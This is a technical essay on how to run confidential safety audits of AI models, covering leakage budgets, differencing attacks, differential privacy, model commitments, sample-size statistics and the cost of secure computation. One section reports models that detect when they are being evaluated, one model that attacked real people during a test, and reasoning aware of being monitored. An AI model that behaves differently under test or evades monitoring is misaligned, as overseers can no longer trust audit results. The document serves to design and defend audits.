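This rules out even commitments between two parties with no outside help, as Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001). Suppose a dishonest party commits to a bit by passing on messages that the environment wrote. The simulator has to tell the trusted party which bit the commitment contains, so it must work this out from the messages alone. If it could, a dishonest receiver could run the same simulator on an honest party's commitment and read the bit, so the commitment would not keep the bit hidden.

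The usual solution is a common reference string, which both parties can read and neither chose. In the ideal world, the simulator creates the string and can build in a secret advantage. In Lindell's example, the string contains a public encryption key. Nobody in the real world knows the matching secret key, but the simulator does, so it can decrypt the attacker's messages without restarting anything. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) uses such a string to build protocols for practically any joint computation.

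In an audit, the obvious danger is that one side generates the string. A developer that did so could keep the secret key and read whatever the auditor encrypted with the public one. Canetti therefore remarks in a later survey that a guarantee of this kind is only as meaningful as its set-up assumption is reasonable. If the protocol accepts a uniformly random string, the parties could take one from a public source of physical randomness. They could also replace the string with several outside servers, most of which must be honest.

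They also need to check whether the protocol can reuse the string. Canetti and Fischlin's first construction needs a string that grows with the total number of commitments that will be made with it, while their second can reuse a short string indefinitely.

### Seventeen unsafe answers, then eighteen

If the parties have done all this properly, the theorem implies that a hundred audits are as safe as a hundred trusted parties running, in Canetti's words, "without any additional coordination". None of these trusted parties knows what the others have released.

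An auditor runs 1,000 prompts and learns that the model gave 17 unsafe answers. It then runs the same prompts plus one more and learns that there were 18. If the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, the extra answer must have been unsafe. Each run was perfectly simulatable, because its simulator needs only that run's count of unsafe answers. The auditor learned about the extra answer by subtracting one permitted result from the other, which it could also have done in the ideal world.

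This is called a differencing attack, and statisticians know it from population data. The reading list *cs208 annotated bibliography* cites Ziv's 2013 description of such an attack on the Israeli census. If a model's answers vary at random, an auditor has to repeat both audits and compare averages, which takes longer but works the same way.

The attack can reveal the verdicts on many prompts. A count between 0 and 1,000 carries just under 10 bits, so an auditor who can't predict any of the verdicts needs at least 101 audits to learn 1,000 of them. Doubling the number of copies for each successive prompt reveals nine verdicts per audit, so 112 audits are enough.

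Several auditors can do this together. If one gets 17 and another gets 18 on almost the same prompts, they only have to compare their results. They don't even have to conspire, because if both publish their counts, anyone who knows the two sets of prompts can subtract. The developer would have trouble noticing the overlap, because the prompts are kept secret from it to protect honest auditors' tests.

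An auditor can easily evade a trusted party that compares each new set with earlier ones and rejects any that are too similar. Take four groups of 500 prompts, A, B, C and D, and one further prompt p. The auditor runs A with B, C with D, A with C, and finally B with D and p. No two sets share more than half their prompts. Suppose the counts of unsafe answers are 17, 15, 20 and 13. The first two audits cover all four groups, and their counts add up to 32. The last two cover the same groups plus p, and their counts add up to 33, so the answer to p was unsafe.

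### Coarser results

Developers can also ask for less precise results. If the trusted party rounds each count to the nearest ten, 17 and 18 both become 20, and subtracting them no longer reveals the difference.

Rounding doesn't prevent the attack, but it raises the number of audits needed from two to at most six. A report of 20 means that the true count is between 15 and 24. Suppose the auditor has about ten other prompts that it knows this model answers unsafely. It replaces harmless prompts in the set with some of these and checks whether the report rises to 30, which happens when the count reaches 25. If eight extra unsafe answers are enough and seven aren't, the original count was 17. The auditor can find this out in at most four further audits by halving the range of possible counts each time. It then keeps seven of the extra prompts in the set, which brings the count to 24, and replaces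 one more harmless prompt with the one it is curious about. The report is 30 if the model answers that prompt unsafely and 20 if it doesn't.

Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same weakness, since a pass mark is also a boundary that an auditor can approach by adjusting the test. Coarse results do reveal less per audit, so they work best when combined with a limit on the number of audits.

### A budget held by the trusted party

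A separate trusted party for each audit can't enforce a limit on total disclosure across audits. Lindell points out that in the theorem for protocols that run one after another, the trusted party keeps no memory between calls. Canetti's 2001 framework allows a trusted party that receives inputs repeatedly and remembers what happened before. The parties can therefore write all the audits of a model as one program with a running disclosure budget.

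1. When the developer registers a model, the trusted party sets a counter to B bits.
2. An auditor who wants an audit states how many different results, N, it could produce. The cost is the base-2 logarithm of N.
3. If the cost is more than the counter, the trusted party refuses.
4. Otherwise, it subtracts the cost and runs the audit.

A budget of 100 bits covers 100 pass-or-fail verdicts or ten exact counts. The trusted party must deduct bits based on the possible results, regardless of the actual result. If it deducted less for unsurprising results, the remaining budget would itself leak information. It must also deduct bits for anything in the leakage function that varies from run to run, and for an abort if the developer's decision to abort could depend on the model.

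At most 2ᴮ different sequences of results are possible, so all the audits together multiply anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2ᴮ. This holds even if the auditors choose each set of prompts after seeing the previous result and pool what they learn.

A limit on total disclosure holds for pooled results only if the auditors share one budget. If five auditors have 100 bits each, together they have 500. But a shared budget lets one auditor use up what another needs, and a developer might invite a friendly auditor to use most of it on easy questions, so someone other than the developer should probably allocate it. If each new version of the model comes with a fresh budget, a developer that releases a slightly retrained model every month discloses up to twelve budgets a year about largely the same secret. But if new versions never get one, auditors will eventually be unable to test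 the model that people are using. These budgets also don't cover what an auditor learns by using the public version of the model like any other customer.

### How much a result helps someone guess

A bit budget treats all bits as equal. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, tries to be more precise by measuring how much a result helps someone to guess a particular secret. One common measure takes the probability of guessing right in one attempt after seeing the result, divides it by the probability before, and expresses the ratio in bits:

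leakage = log₂ (chance after ÷ chance before)

Suppose the auditor thinks the model has a 2% chance of answering the extra prompt unsafely. Before the two audits, the auditor would guess "safe" and be right 98% of the time. Afterwards, it is always right. The leakage is log₂ (1 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.03 bits, although the two counts used almost 20 bits of the budget.

The small number is accurate but could mislead a developer because it averages over all outcomes. In 98% of cases, the auditor merely confirms what it expected. In the other 2%, it learns that something it thought very unlikely is true, and gains log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If an unsafe answer would show that the developer had trained on confidential medical records, that rare case matters more than the average.

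Researchers in the field deal with this by assigning a value to each correct guess and measuring how much the result increases the expected gain. The calculation is exact once someone supplies those values and an estimate of what the auditor believed beforehand. The answer depends on those beliefs, which the developer usually doesn't know. Taking the worst case over all possible beliefs avoids this problem. For a result that involves no randomness, the worst case is the logarithm of the number of possible results, which is the figure the budget already uses.

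For an entire model, the calculation is also impractical, because it would have to cover every set of weights the developer might have had. The calculation is more useful for short secrets. If a model's width has 128 equally likely values, one pass-or-fail verdict can raise the chance of guessing it from one in 128 to at most two in 128. A budget of 100 bits easily protects the weights as a whole but could allow disclosure of the seven-bit width and a dozen other secrets of the same size.

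### Differential privacy

The trusted party can make each result slightly random instead of limiting the number of results. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trusted server that holds a sensitive database and adds carefully chosen random noise to each true answer before releasing it.

Differential privacy states what the noise has to achieve. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set R of possible results,

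Pr[M(x) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in R]

Two databases are usually neighbours if they differ in one person's record. With ε at 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with one database as with its neighbour. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.7, and with ε at 10 it is about 22,000, which gives practically no protection.

Under the basic composition rule, if one release is ε₁-differentially private and another is ε₂-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. When the noise is independent, the probabilities of the two results multiply, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply too, giving e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The rule still holds if the auditor chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. The trusted party can therefore keep a budget of ε, as it can a budget of bits. Asking the same question many times and averaging away the noise doesn't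 get around this budget, because each repetition uses more of it.

The trusted party must generate the noise, or in a real protocol both sides must generate it jointly, because a party that generated the noise by itself could subtract it.

### What the noise can protect

The guarantee depends on which inputs count as neighbours. For training data, the natural choice is two training sets that differ in one record. A developer can make the finished model differentially private in this sense by adding noise during training, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Nothing computed later from the model can weaken the guarantee. Bun (2017) calls this property "postprocessing" in *A Teaser for Differential Privacy*. No number of audits will therefore reveal more about a single record than the training already allowed. The protection is weaker for material that appears many times.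 If the training data contain ten copies of a novel and ε is 1 for each record, the guarantee for the novel is only ε = 10.

Differential privacy also suits an auditor that reuses its prompts, because a developer that receives a count for every new version may gradually work out the prompts. If neighbouring sets of prompts are defined as those that differ in one prompt, their counts differ by at most 1. The trusted party can then add noise from a Laplace distribution with an average magnitude of 1/ε. With ε at 1, the noise has a magnitude below 3 in 95% of reports. A model with 17 unsafe answers would wrongly appear to exceed the pass mark of 20 about 2.5% of the time.

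If the auditor wants to keep the total ε at 1 over twenty reports, though, each report gets an ε of 0.05, and the noise has an average size of 20, which is larger than the count. A larger test solves this. With 100,000 prompts, the pass mark would be 2,000 unsafe answers, and the noise would still have an average size of 20.

The same noise weakens the differencing attack. Two models count as neighbours if they get the same verdict on every prompt except one. If an auditor puts the chance of an unsafe answer to the extra prompt at 2%, and treats it as independent of the other answers, one noisy count with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 5.3%. In practice the answers are often related. If 50 of the prompts ask about the same unreleased product, whether the model knows about the product could change all 50 verdicts, and the guarantee for that fact weakens to ε = 50.

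### Why it doesn't suit one secret model

A developer that wants to protect everything about its model would have to count any two models as neighbours. Consider what this does to a single pass-or-fail verdict. The trusted party can use randomised response, which means that it reports the true verdict with probability p and the opposite one otherwise. A model that passes gets a "pass" with probability p, and a model that fails gets one with probability 1 − p. With ε at 1, the definition requires

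p ≤ e × (1 − p)

so p can be at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%. More than a quarter of the models that ought to fail would receive a pass, and no regulator could use such a certificate. For the verdict to be right 99% of the time, ε would have to be about 4.6, and a pass would then be 99 times as likely for a good model as for a bad one. That is what a useful test should do, and it is also what differential privacy is meant to prevent. Repeating the test doesn't help. A majority of five verdicts with ε at 1 is right about 88% of the time and uses up a total of 5, while a single verdict with ε at 5 would be right more than 99% of the time.

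More noise or better mathematics can't remove this conflict. Differential privacy works for a survey of 100,000 people because the analyst wants to know about the population and doesn't need any one person's answer, but an auditor wants to know about one particular model.

### Which limits can be exact

A specification can state most of these limits exactly, and a trusted party can enforce them. They include the possible values of each result, the rounding, the number of audits, the budget in bits or in ε, the auditors who share it, and the rule for when a new version gets a new budget. If the agreement includes differential privacy, the specification must also define which inputs count as neighbours, because a value such as ε = 1 has no meaning without that definition.

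The size of the budget is a matter of judgement, because no theorem determines whether 100 bits is too many. That depends on which secrets the developer has, what they are worth to a competitor, what auditors already know and what the public gains from another audit, and the developer isn't the best judge of the public's gain. A trial on open models, like the one that makes sense before a first audit, can help the parties choose if the testers may use the whole budget to try to extract the short secrets whose disclosure would do real damage. If a one-bit secret is too valuable to lose, no budget large enough for even one verdict can protect it, so the developer has to restrict the questions instead.

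## Whether the audited model is the right one and the result generalises

An ideal functionality guarantees the right output for whatever inputs the parties submit. In the audit with 1,000 secret prompts, a pass means that some model gave at most 20 unsafe answers to those prompts. The public will probably take a pass to mean that the product is safe. That follows only if the product contains the model the developer submitted, the score holds for untested prompts, and the model behaves in ordinary use as it did during the test.

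### The right answer about the wrong model

The security definition for malicious parties permits input substitution, in which a party gives the protocol a different input from the one it should use. A developer could train a second, extremely cautious model, submit that one for the audit and sell the other. The audit would meet its security definition and the result would be correct for the submitted model, but no customer would use that model.

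A mismatch can also arise innocently. METR (2026) dates its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. In a later report, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". A developer may have only an early version to offer if the test has to finish before the release. METR was open about the dates, but readers who apply its findings to the released model have to assume that the later changes didn't matter much.

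### Tying the result to one model

A commitment can connect the audit to the product. Before the audit, the developer chooses a random string ρ and publishes

C = Hash(M, ρ)

where M is the model, including its weights, inference code and settings, and Hash is a function that turns any input into a short string. The random string keeps M hidden. Without it, anyone who suspected that the developer had merely renamed a public model could hash that model and compare the results.

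The trusted party's program then needs two changes. First, the developer submits ρ along with M, and the trusted party stops if M and ρ don't produce C. Second, the trusted party attaches C to the result, so a pass now applies to the model used to produce C. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor could also sign C.

After the release, a customer who sends a prompt receives the answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind C produced it.

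The commitment C fixes every bit of M, so the model will no longer match C after any change, even a harmless one. This happens if the developer repairs a flaw, adjusts a filter or stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. The mismatch proves that the model changed but does not show how much its behaviour changed. The parties therefore need a rule for which changes require a new audit, and they should audit the version customers will get, at the precision at which it will run.

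### The price of checking

Publishing C takes almost no computation, but proving that each answer came from the committed model takes a lot. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves the computation of each layer separately and links the proofs together, and a user accepts an answer only if all of them match the published commitment. The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes in total for a 12-layer model, but producing such proofs is slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the time for large language models at minutes of computation per query.

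This may be practical for the audit itself. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights and then proves the model's score on text the auditor supplies. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens, counting only the operations that the paper's benchmarks covered, and checking it took less than half a second. A developer could therefore process 1,000 sequences one after another in about 36 hours, but a company that answers millions of customers a day can't add two minutes to each answer.

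It can prove a random sample of its answers instead. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose the following procedure.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model at full numerical precision.
2. For every answer, the developer's server records the scores from which it chose each token and sends the user a commitment to this record.
3. An auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary customer. Only after receiving an answer does the auditor reveal its identity and ask for a proof.
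4. The server recomputes the answer with the model from step 1, keeping the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.

The scores never match exactly, because chips round slightly differently from run to run. But rounding causes much smaller differences than cheating does. In a test with Llama 3 70B, an honest server's token probabilities were off by more than 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. That figure rose to 1.7% when the server used less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and to 11% when it secretly ran the much smaller 8B version.

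Suppose a server cheats on 10% of requests, and checking a false answer exposes it only 1% of the time. Each check has a 0.1% chance of catching the server, so 3,000 checks all miss it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In the experiments, a check exposed a substituted model at least 42% of the time, and at that rate about 70 checks are enough to reach the same 5%. The record-keeping slowed the service by at most 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one, but very few requests need auditing. The prototype recomputed the answers inside a secure enclave, so its speed doesn't show how long the procedure would take with zero-knowledge proofs.

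Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of all requests and can't tell the auditor from other customers. Safety auditors also have to consider other motives. A developer might run the audited model for nearly everyone but give a few large customers a version with fewer restrictions. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer would never receive an answer from that version, however many checks they made. The large customers would have to ask for the proofs themselves, and they may not do so if they prefer the less restricted version.

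Secure enclaves offer a cheaper check, since an attestation can cover the model that the enclave has loaded.

### Answers that look wrong

An auditor that gets no proof can still compare the answers with what it already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies platforms that give an auditor different answers from those they give their users. The audits it considers concern fairness, for example whether a moderation system removes the same share of posts from two groups of people.

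In this method, the auditor collects its own examples with known correct answers, then checks whether the platform's answers are fair and about as accurate as an honest service's would be. An unfair platform that wants to look fair has to change some of its answers, which usually makes them less accurate. If the accuracy falls too far, the auditor concludes that the platform is manipulating the audit.

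This works only if the auditor keeps its examples secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always escape detection. They assume that at least one set of answers is both fair and plausible, and such a platform knows enough to find it. Their detection rates apply only to systems that make yes-or-no decisions, so the rates don't carry over to language models.

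The idea carries over. Suppose the auditor adds 200 harmless chemistry questions to its 1,000 hazardous prompts, and the public version of the model answers 190 of them. If the submitted model answers only 80, the developer has probably submitted a much more cautious model than the one it sells. The trusted party could report this count without showing the auditor any answers, and doing so would disclose less than eight bits. But a developer that knew which questions were harmless could easily make its submitted model answer them.

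### When the developer knows the test

Even if the developer deploys exactly the model it committed to, the score may not hold for other prompts. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the test data beforehand can get a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scores below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Of the nine schemes they reviewed, three had no protection against this, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, as their designers envisaged.

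The experiments mostly used small models and tabular data such as census and credit records, with only preliminary tests on neural networks, so they don't show that a language model would also have a gap of 70 percentage points. But the flaw in the certificates doesn't depend on the type of model. Adding a proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure, like ZKAudit's, doesn't fix the flaw. The two standard statistical tests that Luck and colleagues tried often failed to detect the deception.

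### Commit first, then draw the prompts

The repair starts by changing the quantity being certified. Earlier certificates were about the observed rate, û, which is the share of unsafe answers in the test. The new certificate is about the model's true rate, u, which is the probability that the model answers unsafely when given a prompt drawn from a distribution D. The auditor defines D, which specifies how likely each possible prompt is to appear in a test.

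In the protocol, the developer first commits to its model. The auditor then draws n prompts independently from D and sends them to the developer, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's observed rate is no higher than the pass mark. The pass mark is t + δ, where t is the limit for the true rate and δ is a margin that the parties choose. The protocol gives two guarantees.

- A model with a true rate of t or less passes, except with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²).
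- A model with a true rate above t + 2δ fails, except with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²), even if the developer cheats.

A model in between may pass or fail. The second guarantee also depends on the security of the commitment and the zero-knowledge proof, but their errors are negligible.

The order of the steps is essential because the formula describes how often a random sample misrepresents a model that someone chose beforehand.

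Longer keys make the cryptographic error negligible but don't reduce the sampling error, which only a larger or better sample can do. The certificate should therefore state the sampling error, so that a reader knows how often a bad model would pass.

Committing to the model first is useful even if the prompts stay secret, as in the example audit, because outsiders can then see that the developer fixed the model before the prompts could have leaked.

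### What 1,000 prompts can show

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any model and any distribution:

Pr[|û − u| ≥ δ] ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 5% when δ is about 0.043, so the observed rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. That margin is rather wide for a rule that allows at most 20 unsafe answers. A model that gives exactly 20 unsafe answers passes with an observed rate of 2%, but its true rate could be as high as 6.3%.

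Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it also has to hold for models that fail half the time, whose results vary most between samples. For rare failures, the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound.

| Unsafe answers in 1,000 | Upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 2.9% |

The first row follows from the probability that a model gives no unsafe answers in 1,000, which is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ if its true rate of unsafe answers is u. This probability is 5% when u is about 0.3%, so a model with a perfect score could still give about 3,000 unsafe answers per million hazardous requests.

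The last row shows that a bare pass doesn't establish a true rate of 2% or less. A model whose true rate is exactly 2% passes about 56% of the time, and one slightly above the limit still passes about half the time. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2%, the pass mark has to fall from 20 unsafe answers to 12. This makes the test harder on good models, because one with a true rate of 1% would then fail about 21% of the time.

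More prompts help both sides. Luck and colleagues give two examples that keep both errors below 0.1%, one with 10,000 prompts and a margin of two percentage points, the other with 40,000 prompts and a margin of one. With a 2% limit, the first would set the pass mark at 4% and certify only that the true rate is no higher than 6%. The second would certify that it is no higher than 4%. To certify 3% with errors of at most 5%, the auditor would need about 74,000 prompts using Hoeffding's inequality, but again far fewer using the binomial distribution. With 4,000 prompts and a pass mark of 100, a model with a true rate of 2% fails about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% passes about 3% of the time. AILuminate has enough prompts for this overall, but the 1,000 in each hazard category are too few.

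These figures all assume that the auditor draws the prompts independently from D. An auditor who writes 50 variations on each of 20 questions also has 1,000 prompts, but may learn little more from them than from 20 independent prompts. The auditor can instead write a pool of perhaps 20,000 prompts, commit to it, and use a public source of randomness to select 1,000 after the developer has committed to its model. The result then holds for the pool, but it is a matter of judgement whether the pool resembles the hazardous requests people actually send.

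A low average rate of unsafe answers also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, fifty rewordings have about a 64% chance of getting at least one.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculations do not cover a model that treats test prompts differently from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

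In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, a little over half of them from tests, and asked it questions about where each one came from. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Some of this may reflect subject matter, since the test records were mostly short questions and the real ones leaned towards coding.

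*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several cues that can reveal to a model that it is being tested: rigid formatting such as multiple-choice questions, well-known benchmarks that the model has memorised, and a context from which it can infer that someone is testing a particular ability. An auditor with secret prompts avoids the memorised benchmarks but not necessarily the other cues.

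The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested altered how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others (2026), who found that remarks about being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did.

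Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the measured one.

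Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 don't show the direction of the effect either. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

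Some evaluators limit their conclusions because of this problem. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Why secrecy doesn't solve this

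A secrecy definition restricts what the developer and the auditor learn. It can't hide the prompts from the model, which is part of the developer's input, because the trusted party has to run the model on them. If the model answers a test prompt safely but would answer a similar prompt from a customer unsafely, the safe answer is still the correct output of the function. The real protocol and the ideal world produce the same misleading result, so the security proof is unaffected.

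A commitment doesn't help, because the weights are the same in both cases. Drawing fresh prompts doesn't help either if they all come from a distribution that looks like a test.

It would help if the auditor's hazardous prompts were computationally indistinguishable from those that customers send, meaning that no efficient algorithm could tell them apart. The model and the scoring function together form an efficient algorithm that takes a prompt and outputs 1 if the answer is unsafe, so the rates of unsafe answers on the two sets of prompts would have to be almost equal. This requirement applies to how the auditor writes or collects its prompts, which no cryptographic protocol can control. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that current tests are far from meeting it.

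A confidential audit can make the problem harder to notice. In the strictest version, the auditor sees neither the answers nor the reasoning, so it would not notice if the model wrote "this is a test" before every refusal. The parties could have the trusted party count such remarks and include the count in the result. A low count would be weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI also found that models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

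Measuring the effect directly would be more informative. The auditor could submit 500 requests in two versions, one worded like a benchmark question and the other following real conversations as closely as possible, and the trusted party could report the number of unsafe answers for each version. A large difference would show that the wording of the test affects the score. If the counts were similar, the model might still have recognised both versions as tests.

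## Cryptographic protocols and secure hardware that carry out the definition

No perfectly trusted party exists, so the developer and the auditor need a substitute. They can run a cryptographic protocol between their own computers, the developer can prove that its answers are correct, or both sides can send their secrets to a chip whose contents neither can read. Each method depends on different assumptions about people, mathematics or hardware. The computing time ranges from a few per cent more than an ordinary test to many years.

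### Multiplying two secrets

Most MPC protocols begin by splitting each secret number into random shares. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100 and one of the model's weights is 7. The developer keeps 81 and sends the auditor 26, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Neither share by itself reveals anything about the weight. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares of them. Multiplication is harder, and running a language model requires multiplying billions of weights by numbers that depend on the prompt.

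A common solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. Let x be the weight, 7, and let y be a number derived from the prompt, 6. The parties already hold shares of two random numbers, a = 52 and b = 31, and of their product c, which is 12 modulo 100. Neither party knows a, b or c. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which are 55 and 75 modulo 100, and use the identity

xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + c

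Each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, because it only has to multiply its shares by the two revealed numbers. The shares add up to 25 + 5 + 0 + 12 = 42, as they should. The simulator picks two random numbers in place of 55 and 75, since a and b were random and so every pair was equally likely.

The two parties can prepare a, b and c together using more cryptography, which is slow, or a helper called a dealer can prepare them and hand out the shares. The dealer never sees the weights or the prompts, but a dealer who colludes with one party can expose the other's secrets.

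*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to fairness audits, in which an investigator with sensitive test data checks whether a company's secret model treats two groups of people alike. The largest example used 56 images and a network with 1.48 million parameters. The running time depended heavily on whom the parties trusted.

| Who computes | Everyone follows the rules | A corrupt party may cheat |
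|---|---|---|
| The developer and the investigator | 98 minutes | 11.9 hours |
| Three servers, at most one of them corrupt | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

Adding a third server makes the audit about 200 times faster, but both sides must then trust that no two servers will collude. Running the network took almost all of the 11.9 hours, and calculating the fairness scores took less than four minutes.

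Pentyala and colleagues argue that an audit, unlike a chat with a customer, doesn't need quick results, so the parties may as well choose the strictest setting. That argument is persuasive for a network of this size, but they also expect the running time to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, processing 56 inputs with a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 60 years.

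### What a language model costs

Later protocols are much faster. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for testing models on private benchmarks and compares several ways of doing so on the same kind of machine. For Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, an ordinary run took 0.053 seconds per test item, and secure computation took 12.3 seconds. The full test of 5,153 items would take about 18 hours instead of five minutes, and the two computers would exchange about 199 terabytes.

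Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, and it is for their test, in which the model only has to predict the last word of a passage. To write a 500-token answer, the model would have to run about 500 times.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. The largest model that any of them ran under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. The review extrapolates the resources that four leading methods would need for larger models. The last column below applies those estimates to 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, generated one token at a time.

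| Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Time per token, 70 billion (projected) | 500,000 tokens, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer | 23 to 38 seconds | 115 seconds | 1.8 years |
| Three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 26 years |
| Two parties, partly with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 131 years |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at a time | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 7 years |

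The rows aren't a fair comparison, since each system has its own hardware and assumptions. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems could be compared directly. The first row also leaves out the dealer's work. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of random material per query, which would take about 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces this material from 49 to 37 gigabytes for BERT-large, a much smaller language model.

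With more machines, the parties could process many prompts at once. They could also choose a test that needs less computation. With the first method, a thousand questions with one-token answers would take about 32 hours on a model with 70 billion parameters, not counting the dealer's work. Any scoring function that is itself a language model adds more computation, because it has to run under the same protection.

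Three features of these systems matter more to an auditor than their speed. First, only four of the 62 protect against a party that breaks the rules, while 55 assume that both parties follow them. An auditor can't safely assume that of a developer whose product is at stake.

Second, hiding a model usually means hiding only its weights. Its architecture and the lengths of the texts remain visible, so they belong in the leakage function. *FuseFSS* accounts for this in its security theorem, which holds "with explicit shape leakage", where the shape is the size of each table of numbers in the computation.

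Third, only seven of the 62 systems run the original model exactly. The rest replace operations that are slow under encryption with simpler approximations, or change the architecture. If the approximation changes some answers, the audit gives a correct verdict on a model slightly different from the one on sale. The parties can avoid this problem by specifying the approximate model in the ideal functionality and measuring, on open prompts, how often its answers differ from the original's.

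### Homomorphic encryption and its assumptions

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The auditor encrypts its prompts with its own key and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can read. The two sides don't have to exchange messages during the computation, so a slow connection adds little delay.

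Running the model on encrypted prompts keeps the prompts private but doesn't guarantee that the result is genuine. If the pass or fail verdict is also computed under encryption, a dishonest developer could skip the test, encrypt the word "pass" with the auditor's public key, and send it back. To rule this out, the developer has to prove that it did the calculation, which requires further computation.

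The method is improving. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a system called THEMIS to run all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on an encrypted 128-token input with a single graphics processor (GPU). *TurboFHE* (2026) runs the much smaller BERT-Base in 8.1 seconds on eight GPUs. Both models are still much smaller than the ones auditors most want to test.

Encryption of this kind is secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Cachemir* (2026), for example, uses numbers large enough to reach the usual "128-bit" security level when running Llama 3 8B. The best known attack should then take about 2¹²⁸ steps, though nobody has proved that no better attack exists.

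Practical homomorphic encryption schemes use lattices with extra structure, which speeds up the calculations but may also help an attacker. Other kinds of encryption rely on similar lattices with very different parameters, so evidence that one of them is safe or broken doesn't show whether homomorphic encryption is safe. The parties would need an analysis of the parameters they plan to use, repeated whenever someone publishes a better attack.

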